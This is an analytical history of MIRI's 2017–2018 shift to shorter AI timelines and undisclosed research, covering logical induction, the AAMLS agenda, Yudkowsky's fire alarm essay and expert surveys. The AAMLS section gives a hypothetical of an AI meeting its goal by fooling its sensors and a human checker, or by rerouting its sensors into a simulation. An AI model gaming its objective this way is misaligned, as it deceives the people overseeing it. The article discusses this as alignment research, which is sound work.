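# MIRI's shorter AI timelines and its turn to undisclosed research, 2017 to 2018

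## MIRI and its work before 2017

In the mid-2010s, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, did mathematical research on how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. In April 2017 it announced that its senior staff now thought human-level AI was more likely to arrive soon than they had previously believed. By November 2018 it had started a new research program that relied heavily on software engineering, had set out to hire about ten people, and had decided to keep most of its results private.

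MIRI first announced that its AI timelines had shortened, but it also gave other reasons for its later decisions, and some of its plans predated the change. The decisions are only as sound as the forecast unless those other reasons were enough to justify them, in which case they could be right even if AI took longer to develop. Because the research was no longer public, MIRI's stated reasons are a large part of what outsiders can still examine.

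### Purpose, people and money

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the organisation in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its stated mission at first was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" itself, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an online chronology. By 2013 it had been renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and was giving up public events for mathematical work on AI safety. Yudkowsky stayed on as a researcher and wrote about the theory of AI safety. Nate Soares became executive director in 2015 and set the strategy. Malo Bourgon became chief operating officer in 2016. By spring 2017 he had taken over staff management and other administration from Soares, who wanted more time for research, according to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017).

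Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Alignment is the problem of making a powerful AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, used a slightly stricter definition, calling a smarter-than-human system aligned only if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems more powerful, whether or not it makes them safer. Alignment and capabilities research can overlap. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that progress on their own problems might make intelligent systems in general easier to design, though they thought it would make aligned ones "markedly easier" to design.

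A person's timelines are their probabilities for when someone will build AGI, and shorter timelines put more probability on early dates. MIRI's timelines covered a wide range in 2016. In its appeal to donors that autumn, Soares wrote that smarter-than-human AI "could be 15 years away, or 150 years".

In the same appeal he argued that the space of possible smarter-than-human systems is very large, and that only a small part of it contains designs anyone could align. He did not expect developers to find such a design unless they had a fairly principled understanding of how their systems reason. Most of MIRI's work therefore aimed at "seeding the field with ideas", so that the people who eventually built AGI would have more understandable designs to choose from. This plan depended on other researchers reading MIRI's work, which is partly why its later turn to private research is surprising.

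In autumn 2016 MIRI employed six research fellows and one assistant research fellow, and had five associates and two interns on contract. By its own figures, it budgeted about $1.75 million for the year, up from $1.65 million in 2015 and $950,000 in 2014. MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) gives a higher figure for income, $2,285,200 from 571 donors, which was 44% more than the year before. The largest contributions were $500,000 from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, and $300,000 from the entrepreneur Blake Borgeson. Open Philanthropy made its grant "despite our strong reservations about MIRI's research".

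MIRI wanted to expand before the April 2017 announcement. From mid-2015 its goal was a core team of roughly ten researchers, and by autumn 2016 Soares was telling donors that he eventually wanted 13 to 17 technical staff on a budget of $3–4 million. Shorter timelines can therefore explain at most a change in the pace of expansion or in the kind of person MIRI looked for.

### Agent Foundations and logical induction

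MIRI had two public research agendas. The older one, Agent Foundations, dates from 2014 and concerns how an idealised reasoner should think, decide and reason about itself. Soares and Fallenstein defended this abstract approach with the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could in principle play perfectly, by searching the whole tree of possible moves and replies. The full tree is far too big to search, but Shannon's description made clear what programmers' shortcuts were approximating. MIRI wanted an equivalent description for general intelligence before anyone built it. Soares and Fallenstein expected the work to help whether AGI was ten years away or a hundred.

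One of their problems was the lack of a theory of what Soares and Fallenstein called logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already knows. Suppose a ball drops into a sealed box, rolls through a complicated contraption, and comes out of one of two chutes. Someone who doesn't know which contraption is inside is uncertain in the ordinary way. Someone who has the complete blueprint may also be uncertain, because tracing the ball's path would take too long. Standard probability theory can't represent this second kind of uncertainty, because it assumes that anyone who knows the machine's design also knows everything that follows from it.

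*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), the agenda's best-known result, was an answer to this problem. It begins with an example in which the standard theory fails badly. Let D be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If D is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies D, since a mathematical truth follows from anything. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). So if D is true, a perfect reasoner must be at least as sure of D as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating any digits. A sensible person who has not done the calculation would give D a probability of about one in ten.

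Their remedy treats probabilities as prices in a market:

1. Every mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the statement is the price of the share, so 50% means 50 cents.
2. A slow process proves theorems one after another, and the reasoner has to set prices before the proofs arrive.
3. Traders buy and sell at those prices. Each trader follows a strategy that a computer can work out in polynomial time, which roughly means without the work exploding as the problem grows.
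4. The prices are acceptable if no such trader, with a limit on how much it can lose, can make unbounded profits over time. This is the logical induction criterion.

If the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" stayed at 50 cents for every large n, a trader could sell one share for each n, collecting 50 cents each time and paying out a dollar on about one share in ten. The trader's profit would average about 40 cents per share and grow without limit. The criterion rules this out, so the prices have to settle near 10 cents if there is no quick way to predict the digits.

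Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that meets the criterion and proved that the criterion implies many other good properties. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), the post in which Soares announced the result, gives a more accessible example. If a mathematician keeps producing conjectures that are hard to prove but turn out true, the algorithm will start giving new ones high probability well before it could check them. The algorithm also handles sentences about its own probabilities. For a sentence amounting to "my probability for this is below 50% today", it assigns a probability so close to 50% that no efficient method can tell whether it is above or below.

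The algorithm wastes computing power, and its guarantees hold either in the limit of infinite time or with poor bounds on how long one must wait. The authors called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They did not claim that it made any AI system safer, and Soares was only cautiously optimistic that it would help with problems related to alignment. Any competent mathematician could check the definitions and proofs, and outsiders took notice. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016) introduced the problem to readers of a mathematics blog, and in *Stuff That’s Happened* the computer scientist Scott Aaronson told his readers about a "major 130-page paper" on a question they had often raised with him.

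### Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems

The second agenda, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" (AAMLS), was led by the MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor and came out in July 2016. It starts from the kind of AI that people were building at the time. To make a neural network, programmers set up a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, instead of writing out the network's behaviour line by line. They then train it by gradient descent, which means repeatedly measuring the error on examples and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce it. The trained network can work very well even when its makers have little idea how it works.

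*Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a set of talk slides for MIRI's "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" (AAMLS) agenda, lists among its assumptions that AGI might come soon and that future systems might closely resemble present ones. MIRI launched the agenda in the post *New paper* (2016), where it planned to split its research time about evenly between AAMLS and Agent Foundations, which was "more agnostic" about when and how AGI would arrive. MIRI was thus hedging against short timelines nine months before it announced that it found them more probable. It nevertheless cut back work on AAMLS in 2017.

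*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) described eight problems. One is how to give a system a goal about the world when all it receives is sensor data. Suppose the goal is to put a sandwich in a room, and the trainers supply a camera, a scale, and a person who presses a button when food appears. The system could satisfy all three without a sandwich by placing a printed photograph in front of the camera, putting a rock of the right weight on the scale, and fooling the person.

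Their sketch of a solution runs as follows. Let S be a complete state of the world as the system models it, and let G be a state in which there is certainly a sandwich in the room. Find a function φ that boils each state down to a short list of numbers, and score states by how close they come to G:

U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖

where the bars stand for distance. Everything now depends on φ. If the designers choose it so that φ(S) predicts what the sensors would show after any later action, the photograph scores badly, because moving the camera would expose it.

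A more capable system could unplug its sensors and connect them to a simulated world in which the sandwich passes every future test, and that state would look just like success. Taylor and colleagues also suggested requiring φ to change only slowly from one moment to the next. Just before the system enters the simulation, it could still back out and see the empty table, so the state at that moment is far from G. If φ cannot jump, the state just afterwards must be far from G too. Taylor and colleagues thought the idea was plausible but still needed formal and experimental work. Most of the eight problems were at about the same stage.

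### How MIRI dealt with the outside world

Until 2017 MIRI did most of this work publicly. In 2016 it ran a month-long colloquium with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which included eighteen talks by researchers such as Stuart Russell and Paul Christiano. It also ran six further workshops, three for each agenda. MIRI researchers and associates had two papers at that year's Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, a leading venue. One, on agents that a human can safely interrupt, had a co-author at the AI company DeepMind.

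MIRI posted unfinished work on a public website, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. Early steps towards logical induction appeared there before the paper did, and MIRI's October newsletter (2016) listed four new posts building on it. Some work did stay private. In a comment under its autumn appeal, MIRI conceded that in less optimistic scenarios its public output lagged behind its private research, but it described this lag as a backlog rather than a policy of withholding research.

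MIRI also forecast its own progress and then graded it, on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"):

| Research area | 2015 forecast | 2015 result | 2016 forecast | 2016 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty, and learning about a world one is part of | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Reasoning about agents smarter than oneself | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Error tolerance (limiting the harm from design mistakes) | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
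| Value specification (stating the right goals) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

This is more than most research groups offer, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because MIRI graded its own work and Soares's forecasts for 2016, made early that year, were not published until August. MIRI (2016) promised earlier publication from 2017 on. Still, the results are not flattering to MIRI. The disappointments of 2016 are in the last two rows, where AAMLS falls. MIRI made the most progress on the abstract questions and the least on the agenda meant for AGI that arrived soon and resembled existing machine learning.

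Bourgon attributed the shortfall partly to the preliminary state of the work and partly to the time spent writing. Asked about the year's biggest mistake in a public question session that MIRI held in October (MIRI, 2016), Soares had likewise answered that the staff had probably spent too much time writing up results and proposals. Bourgon's review included a plan for less paper-writing in 2017. Neither of them linked this to when AGI might arrive, so MIRI's retreat from publishing began partly as a concern about how researchers spent their time.

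### The public statements of 2017 and 2018

- **April 2017:** MIRI announces that its senior staff have shorter timelines, and that some exploratory research will stay private at least through late 2017.
- **October 2017:** Yudkowsky publishes an essay on how little warning there may be before AGI arrives.
- **December 2017:** MIRI opens its year-end fundraiser and tells donors about its changed plans.
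- **November 2018:** Soares describes the new research program in general terms and announces that MIRI will keep results private by default.

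## What MIRI said about how soon AGI might arrive

In April 2017, MIRI announced that its research staff, on average, gave AGI before 2035 a "moderately higher" probability than they had a year or two earlier. The researchers had no consensus about timelines, and their combined estimate still put "medium-to-high probability" on nobody having built AGI by 2035.

MIRI attached no numbers to these phrases, so the ones here are invented to show how big such a change might be. If the average had risen from 25% to 35%, the odds would have gone from 25:75 (about 0.33) to 35:65 (about 0.54), an increase by a factor of roughly 1.6. Statisticians call this multiplier a Bayes factor. It measures how much likelier the new evidence was if AGI is coming before 2035 than if it isn't. For example, news with an 80% chance of appearing if AGI is coming before 2035, and a 50% chance if it isn't, has a Bayes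 factor of 1.6. That is fairly weak evidence, and someone who started at 25% would still give 65% to later dates after updating on it. Going from 25% to 75% would require a Bayes factor of 9.

The real figures may have been different, but an average probability far above 50% for AGI before 2035 would be hard to reconcile with MIRI's wording. MIRI had already treated early dates as possible in autumn 2016, when Soares gave donors a range of 15 to 150 years, which began in 2031.

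### Money, ambition and profit

MIRI listed four pieces of evidence for the change and said the list was far from exhaustive. Three concern how much effort the world would put into AI, and only the fourth, AlphaGo, bears directly on how much effort AGI would need.

One was that AI research had become more exciting and better funded, which MIRI expected to draw in more of the most talented people, including those still choosing a career. This is reasonable evidence that more people would work on AI, but it is less clear how much faster the field would then move. In its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the forecasting research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers how much less progress there would have been over the previous decade with half as much researcher effort. The median answer was 30% less. For half the funding, it was 40% less. If they were right, extra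 people and money help, but less than proportionally. Excitement can also fade. Earlier AI booms showed much the same signs before "winters" in which enthusiasm and funding collapsed.

MIRI also pointed out that leading groups (DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's laboratory FAIR) now stated AGI as their goal, and that researchers seemed more willing to think about general intelligence. This is evidence of what people were trying to do, but only weak evidence of how close they were, since an ambitious goal also helps a laboratory recruit and get press coverage. Fashion probably played some part too. In an early 2017 newsletter, MIRI reported FAIR's proposal for measuring progress towards AGI as a sign that AGI was becoming "a trendier goal". The field had also been ambitious before. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, reviewed the forecasting evidence in *AI Timelines* (2021)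 and cited research that put the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, though it also found that people commonly exaggerate how wild the predictions of that period were.

The last item in this group was that research groups associated with AGI showed "much clearer external signs of profitability". A profitable laboratory can survive investors losing interest, so profits make another AI winter less likely. But MIRI named no companies and gave no figures, and a firm can earn a lot from speech recognition or advertising without getting closer to general intelligence.

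These three observations are also not independent of each other or of AlphaGo. Money, ambition and profit all tend to follow when a technology starts to work, and AlphaGo was the most famous case of AI starting to work. Anyone who counted the four as separate evidence would have shortened their timelines too much.

### AlphaGo and the number of missing ideas

AlphaGo is DeepMind's program for playing Go, a board game with too many possible continuations for a computer to search them all. Strong human players rely heavily on recognising good and bad patterns. DeepMind trained neural networks to suggest moves and judge who was winning, and combined them with a search through likely continuations. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. By early 2017 it had won 60 games in a row against top professionals.

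In a footnote to the April post, MIRI wrote that fairly general algorithms, given a lot of computing power, had gone within a few months from losing to the weakest professionals to dominating the strongest. It considered this the relevant news, rather than any large conceptual advance. Existing techniques had met "surprisingly few obstacles" on a task that was hard for humans and depended on pattern recognition. MIRI therefore lowered its estimate of how many major conceptual breakthroughs AI would need to rival humans in other domains.

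The weak point is the step from Go to other domains. Computers had beaten the best humans at a prestigious game before, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and people learned more from that about chess than about progress towards AGI. Yudkowsky took up this objection in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He thought such disappointments happen because nobody knows in advance which impressive tasks have easy solutions, so the first ones computers master tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. Deep Blue's methods were hard to use for anything except chess, but AlphaGo's looked to him like relatively general methods that DeepMind had applied to Go. He also reasoned that if the human brain had some powerful general learning method that machines would struggle to match, it should have shown in Go. He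 concluded that human learning was less impressive, and easier to imitate with gradient descent and many processors, than he had thought.

This is a good reply to the comparison with Deep Blue, but it leaves out how AlphaGo learned. AI Impacts told its survey respondents that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee Sedol had probably played 50,000 in his life, and asked when a program might beat the best players with only a human amount of practice. By those estimates, AlphaGo played about 2,000 times as many games as Lee. Go suits learning by mass practice because the rules are exact, every game has a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games quickly. A program that has to learn how to run a company or do original science has none of these advantages. AlphaGo was therefore strong evidence about tasks that a program can easily practice many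 times, but weaker evidence about other tasks.

The time saved by needing fewer ideas also depends on how long each idea takes to find. If, hypothetically, AGI needed five breakthroughs and each took a decade, learning that it needed only four would shorten the estimate from fifty years to forty. MIRI published no estimate of how many breakthroughs were needed or how long each would take. Yudkowsky added that AlphaGo's method obviously would not scale to AGI by itself.

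### The fire alarm essay

MIRI published Yudkowsky's essay on its blog on 13 October 2017. It became the best-known statement of how MIRI thought about timelines, although it gives no estimate of when AGI might arrive.

Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled out questionnaires while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded 10% of the time. Five of eight groups of three ordinary students did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. The usual explanation is that each person tries to look calm and takes everyone else's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. In Yudkowsky's view, a fire alarm solves this problem. It is poor evidence of a fire, worse than smoke under a door, but everybody hears it and knows that everybody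 else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

He was arguing against people who thought AGI was too distant for anyone to do useful alignment work yet. They were in effect planning to wait for a signal, and he gave several reasons why this was a bad plan.

He took the simplest argument from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers learned that aliens would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it immediately. Someone who proposed to wait should at least have a schedule for what to start and when. The argument's only assumption about timelines is that AGI will come eventually.

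Yudkowsky also drew on the history of technology. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. If even the people who were about to succeed could not see it coming, Yudkowsky argued, a general feeling that AGI is decades away is weak evidence that it is. He said the feeling amounts to "I don't see how to do this", which people would feel whether AGI was fifty years away or two.

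The examples show that such surprises happen, but not how often. Yudkowsky picked two cases where the technology arrived early and none where people expected a technology soon and it didn't come. In a MetaFilter discussion of the essay two days after it appeared, one reader objected that AI had the opposite problem, since it had been "ten years away" for longer than the reader had been alive. Yudkowsky did concede that people had also been saying "fifty years" sixty years earlier.

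A reader on the LessWrong forum made a neater point with a 20-sided die. Someone rolling it until a 1 comes up should expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 appears, because the chance on each roll is 1 in 20. Similarly, a forecaster could say "fifty years" until just before the event without having made a mistake. This supports Yudkowsky's conclusion that no clear warning will come, but it makes Wright's error look less like a failure of judgement.

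Yudkowsky then argued that the date depends on what the best-informed people know, which most people don't know. Physicists outside Fermi's project could still have thought nuclear energy was fifty years off while his reactor was running in Chicago. Sarah Constantin, who worked on applications of AI and thought AGI was probably farther away than Yudkowsky did, replied on LessWrong that this was technically true but not probabilistic enough. A secret project might exist, she argued, but seeing no sign of one is weak evidence against it. She agreed that useful safety research was probably already under way, and concluded that she didn't really disagree about the absence of a fire alarm.

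He also thought it was a mistake to judge the future by present tools. Researchers who had struggled for months to get a system working felt that AGI was remote. But he estimated that in 2017 one computer science graduate could do in a week anything the whole research community could have done with neural networks about five years earlier. He argued that researchers on frontier projects will always find their work hard, because nobody pays them to do what is easy, so the difficulty doesn't show how soon AGI will arrive.

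His last argument was that confident statements about distant AGI rested on no model at all. At a conference where most of a panel of well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked for the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other was scoring 80 to 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that people resolve by common sense. The best Winograd result at the time was between 50 and 60%, and a paper that reached up to 70% came out within a few months. He acknowledged that the prediction still held, but his point was that the panel had hesitated, when people who know what will be impossible in ten years should find it easy to say what will be impossible in two.

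He also cited a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance of full automation in 121 years when asked about occupations, and in 44 years when asked about tasks. He took this as a sign that respondents were saying what sounded respectable. Readers on LessWrong pointed out that the researchers who gave the later date had first answered questions about several specific jobs, including one they expected to be automated especially late. They then had to put "all occupations" later still. The answers were still inconsistent, but not necessarily for the reason he gave.

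Yudkowsky concluded that there would be signs of AGI approaching, but that people would always be able to dispute them. AlphaGo might have been such a sign, but nobody could prove whether it was. He proposed a test for people who found a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years too uncertain to act on. They should imagine that everyone else also believed the 50% estimate and thought it right to act. If acting then felt easy, fear of looking foolish had been stopping them.

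### What the essay does and does not claim

Yudkowsky's argument for starting alignment research now does not imply that AGI is near, and someone who expects AGI in 2090 could accept all of it. He wrote that he did not mean "we know that AGI is imminent", and that after the next breakthrough nobody would know how many more were needed. He doubted that anyone could confidently time such a development more than a year or two ahead, which applies to optimists and sceptics alike.

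The essay mainly argues that people should act without waiting for better probabilities. Readers can easily get a different impression, because nearly all his examples are of people who thought a technology was farther off than it was. MIRI did little to prevent this. In *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017), it referred donors to the essay for more on its "new views" of the strategic situation, together with the April post, which does report a change in probabilities.

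Katja Grace, who had led the survey that Yudkowsky cited, wrote the most thorough reply in 2021. She agreed with about half of the essay but thought he was wrong about fire alarms. She described a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which an alarm also rang, and the people sitting with actors still stayed in the room. In another video, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do. In a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store, all ten people who died were in the restaurant, where diners had been unwilling to leave their meals. She argued that if real alarms often fail to get people moving, people must usually escape danger in some other way. In her account, evidence builds up, people argue about it, and a few risk embarrassment by speaking early, which makes it easier for everyone else.

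Grace accepted that fear of embarrassment slows this process but denied that it stops it, so she rejected the choice between acting now and waiting for an alarm that never comes. Her evidence on alarms is mostly videos and anecdotes, which show that alarms can fail but not how often. On AI, though, her own survey supports her. In 2016, with nothing like a fire alarm, 48% of the machine learning researchers surveyed already wanted society to give research on AI risks more priority, and only 12% wanted less. Grace and Yudkowsky differed less in practice than it sounds, since both wanted people to correct for the social pressure to look calm. Their disagreement matters most to someone who is still unconvinced. Grace would have that person keep weighing new evidence, while Yudkowsky thought that more evidence was unlikely to settle the matter in time.

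### The wording of November 2018

A year later MIRI expressed more urgency but made no stronger claims about dates. In the November 2018 update on MIRI's new research, Soares wrote that haste was essential and that many at MIRI were "somewhat alarmed by the speed of recent machine learning progress", though they were quite uncertain about when the deadline would come. He said many staff considered short timelines "at least plausible", reported significant disagreement inside MIRI, and said he would not be comfortable with a plan that was safe only if timelines were short. He gave no probability and did not mention 2035.

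Soares thought that AGI was likely to cause an existential catastrophe, especially if developers built it with methods that nobody understood well, and that the research needed to prevent this would take a long time. These beliefs gave him reason to move quickly even if AGI had only a modest chance of arriving early.

### Other forecasts, then and now

The best comparison from the period is the survey by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2018), *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. The survey ran in May and June 2016, after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, so the respondents had seen the same evidence that impressed MIRI. They estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On average,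 they put the chance at 10% within 9 years and 50% within 45, or by about 2061. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected it in 30 years, and those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74.

These numbers depend heavily on the form of the question, as the median answers published by AI Impacts show. Some respondents gave the number of years until an even chance, and others gave the chance within a fixed period:

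| What machines can do | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every task (high-level machine intelligence) | 40 | 10% |
| The job of an AI researcher | 50 | 1% |
| All occupations | 90 | 0.01% |

Machines that can do every task can also do AI research and every other job, so the top row should not have the earliest dates. Yet the estimated chance of the most demanding achievement within 20 years was a thousand times the chance of automating all occupations in that time. Most of these researchers had probably never worked out a consistent view, and Yudkowsky said roughly the same about them.

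The survey supports a figure of about 10 to 20% for high-level machine intelligence by the mid-2030s. The lower number is the table's median for 2036, and the higher one is Karnofsky's reading of the averaged answers. Earlier expert forecasts were similar. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, reports a 2014 survey of the most-cited living AI scientists, whose median answers were a 10% chance by 2024 and a 50% chance by 2050. MIRI's April statement is consistent with these forecasts, because "medium-to-high" describes both an 80% and a 60% chance of no AGI by 2035. MIRI's researchers may well have expected AGI much sooner than the wider field did, but what they published does not establish this.

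The experts' shorter-range predictions have held up reasonably well. The survey also asked about 32 specific milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared those forecasts with what AI could do after the release of ChatGPT. Its author warned that the grading was subjective but found it hard to judge the forecasts overall as anything other than "just right". So forecasts pooled from many researchers can be useful over several years, even if individual experts struggle to give a prediction when asked.

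Forecasters have since raised their estimates of the chance of AGI by 2035, as MIRI did in 2017. A participant in the online discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030* cited a later survey in which AI experts gave a 25% chance of AI that does all tasks better than a human by 2032, which is higher than the 2016 survey supported for 2036. According to the same participant, those experts still expected the automation of all jobs to take much longer, so the inconsistency in the 2016 survey remained. Forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, have also moved to earlier dates.

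MIRI's April 2017 post did not define AGI, so its estimate can only be compared loosely with these later forecasts. Nobody can grade the estimate yet, because 2035 is still more than eight years away. Even the outcome will not show how good the estimate was, because MIRI gave no number.

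## How shorter timelines were meant to change priorities

In April 2017 MIRI concluded from its new forecast that it should pay more attention to the groups already working on AGI and favour somewhat different research. It said it had already been moving in both directions "for various reasons" and was now doing so "more quickly and confidently".

### Existing groups and newcomers

The argument about existing groups is that a new organisation needs years to hire people and catch up with the leaders, so if AGI arrives sooner, fewer newcomers will become important before it does. The groups already in the field will then have more influence over how AGI turns out, so a small nonprofit that wants to affect the outcome should invest in its ties with them.

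The weak point in this argument is how long newcomers need to become important. OpenAI had existed for only sixteen months when MIRI named it among the top AI groups. MIRI also cited the growing money and interest in AI as evidence for shorter timelines, and these should bring in newcomers faster. If an important new group appears every three years, shortening the time to AGI from 24 years to 18 would reduce the number of newcomers from eight to six. But if the extra money means a new group every two years, there would be nine in those 18 years.

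MIRI also had a reason for closer ties that doesn't depend on timelines. In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", an agenda for studying safety with existing machine learning methods. MIRI responded by spending less time on outreach to the AI community at large and more on collaborations with researchers it knew at OpenAI, Google Brain, DeepMind and elsewhere. It didn't explain why, but presumably there was less need to persuade the field once well-known researchers were making a case for safety work. Amodei and Olah helped found a new AI company, Anthropic, in 2021. Its founding counts against the idea that few important newcomers would appear, but it supports MIRI's practical advice, since ties to researchers can continue after they change jobs.

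In April 2017 MIRI had a joint research project with DeepMind and said it was on good terms with OpenAI. It planned to compare its background assumptions with theirs, and to write up guidelines for AGI projects and explain why it thought alignment was difficult. By November 2018 its emphasis had changed. Nate Soares wrote that MIRI was not trying to influence the field at all, because most of the world's safety-motivated research activity already went into outreach and MIRI was better suited to research. He didn't suggest that timelines had lengthened. If anything he sounded more worried about the pace of progress, so the forecast alone can't have made relationships a priority.

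### Research that pays off in time

MIRI also concluded that shorter timelines favour quick work on systems like the existing ones. Research can help only if it produces results before AGI arrives, so having less time favours projects that can finish early. AGI that arrives soon is also more likely to resemble present-day machine learning, because there is less time for anyone to develop something different.

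The size of the change in the forecast determines how strongly shorter timelines favour faster projects. In an invented example, Project A takes 6 years and is worth 1 if it finishes before AGI arrives, while Project B takes 14 years and is worth 2 on the same condition. Each project's expected value is its worth multiplied by the chance that it finishes in time.

| Forecast | Chance of no AGI within 6 years | Chance of no AGI within 14 years | Value of A | Value of B |
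|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 75% | 0.95 | 1.5 |
| After a moderate shift | 90% | 65% | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| After a large shift | 80% | 35% | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The moderate shift hurts B more than A, but B still wins comfortably. Only the large shift reverses the order.

More generally, B ranks above A if B's value divided by A's is greater than A's chance of finishing in time divided by B's. That threshold starts at 95/75, or about 1.27, and rises to about 1.38 with the moderate shift and about 2.29 with the large one. The moderate shift therefore changes the order only if B is worth between 1.27 and 1.38 times as much as A, so the two projects must have been almost tied to begin with.

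MIRI described its own change as moderate. The large shift would also be hard to reconcile with MIRI's April statement, which still gave medium-to-high probability to no AGI by 2035. If the chance of no AGI by 2031, fourteen years from 2017, were only 35%, the chance of none by 2035 would be even lower.

These figures leave out how closely AGI will resemble present machine learning, which could matter more. Suppose A is worth 2 if AGI resembles present systems and nothing otherwise. With a 50% chance of resemblance, its average worth is 1, as before. If the chance rises to 65%, its average worth rises to 1.3. After the moderate shift, A's expected value is then 1.17, compared with 1.3 for B. The chance of resemblance would have to pass about 72% for A to overtake B. So a modest change in dates can matter if it comes with a considerable change in what people expect AGI to look like. MIRI said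 its views had moved in this direction but not how far.

A small research group could also have reason to favour A without expecting AGI soon. In a footnote to the written version of her talk on the machine learning agenda, AAMLS, Jessica Taylor noted that someone who believes in long timelines might still focus on short ones because they are more urgent. If AGI is forty years away, other people will have time to do the work later, but if it is ten years away, only the people already working on the problem can help.

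### The reduction of the machine learning agenda

AAMLS, which MIRI had designed for AGI that came soon and resembled existing systems, looks like the kind of research these conclusions favoured. It also suited the conclusion about existing groups. When MIRI (2016) announced the agenda in May 2016, it expected AAMLS to make collaboration with mainstream AI researchers easier, because the agenda was more clearly connected to their work than logical uncertainty was.

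In 2017 MIRI thought that the kind of AGI that AAMLS was meant for had become more likely, but it cut back its work on the agenda. In its review of the year, MIRI (2018) reported that it still considered the problems highly important but had so far found work on them "less obviously tractable" than its other research. The researchers on the agenda had also moved on to other projects, and MIRI didn't say whether this was a cause or a result of the cutback.

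The change had probably begun before the April announcement. On 21 March 2017 Soares recorded his forecasts of MIRI's public research progress for the rest of the year. He gave the lowest score, 1 out of 5, to error tolerance and value specification, the two categories that contained most AAMLS work. A year earlier he had given both a 3. The forecasts reflected both how many hours MIRI meant to invest and how hard the problems were, so a change in either could explain the drop. But MIRI also said in April that Taylor, who led the agenda, had recently been working on a problem about induction that was closer to Agent Foundations.

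Tractability is a believable reason, though MIRI changed its mind quickly. In July 2016 it had presented the AAMLS topics as ones that "appear tractable today". One of those topics illustrates the difficulty. Suppose a program learns to recognise tanks from pictures in which every tank is under a cloudy sky and every picture without a tank is sunny. The pictures don't determine whether it should detect tanks or clouds. When given a picture of a tank in sunshine, the program should detect this ambiguity and ask a person.

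An existing method called "Knows What It Knows" learning does this in simple cases:

1. The program keeps a set of models that have done well on the examples so far.
2. When a new picture arrives, it works out the probability that each model gives to "tank".
3. If these probabilities differ by more than a chosen margin ε, the program asks a person for the label and uses it to narrow down the set of models.
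4. If they agree to within ε, it answers by itself.

If the set of possible models is small or of a simple linear kind, the program can, with high probability, keep every answer within ε of the truth without asking too often. But the guarantee also requires one of the models to be exactly right, and a real program can't count on this because the world is much more complicated than any model it can hold.

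Taylor tried a weaker requirement. Let Q(f) be the probability the program initially gives to a possible rule f for labelling pictures, and P(f) the probability it ought to give. She assumed that, for every f,

Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k

The program may be wrong about how likely a rule is, but it never gives the rule less than 1/k of the probability it should. Her early results suggested that such a program could perform well and avoid catastrophic mistakes in at least some settings. She had not finished the work when MIRI posted her talk in February 2017. She seems to have been making progress on a hard problem, so MIRI was judging which research deserved its limited time, not concluding that the approach had failed.

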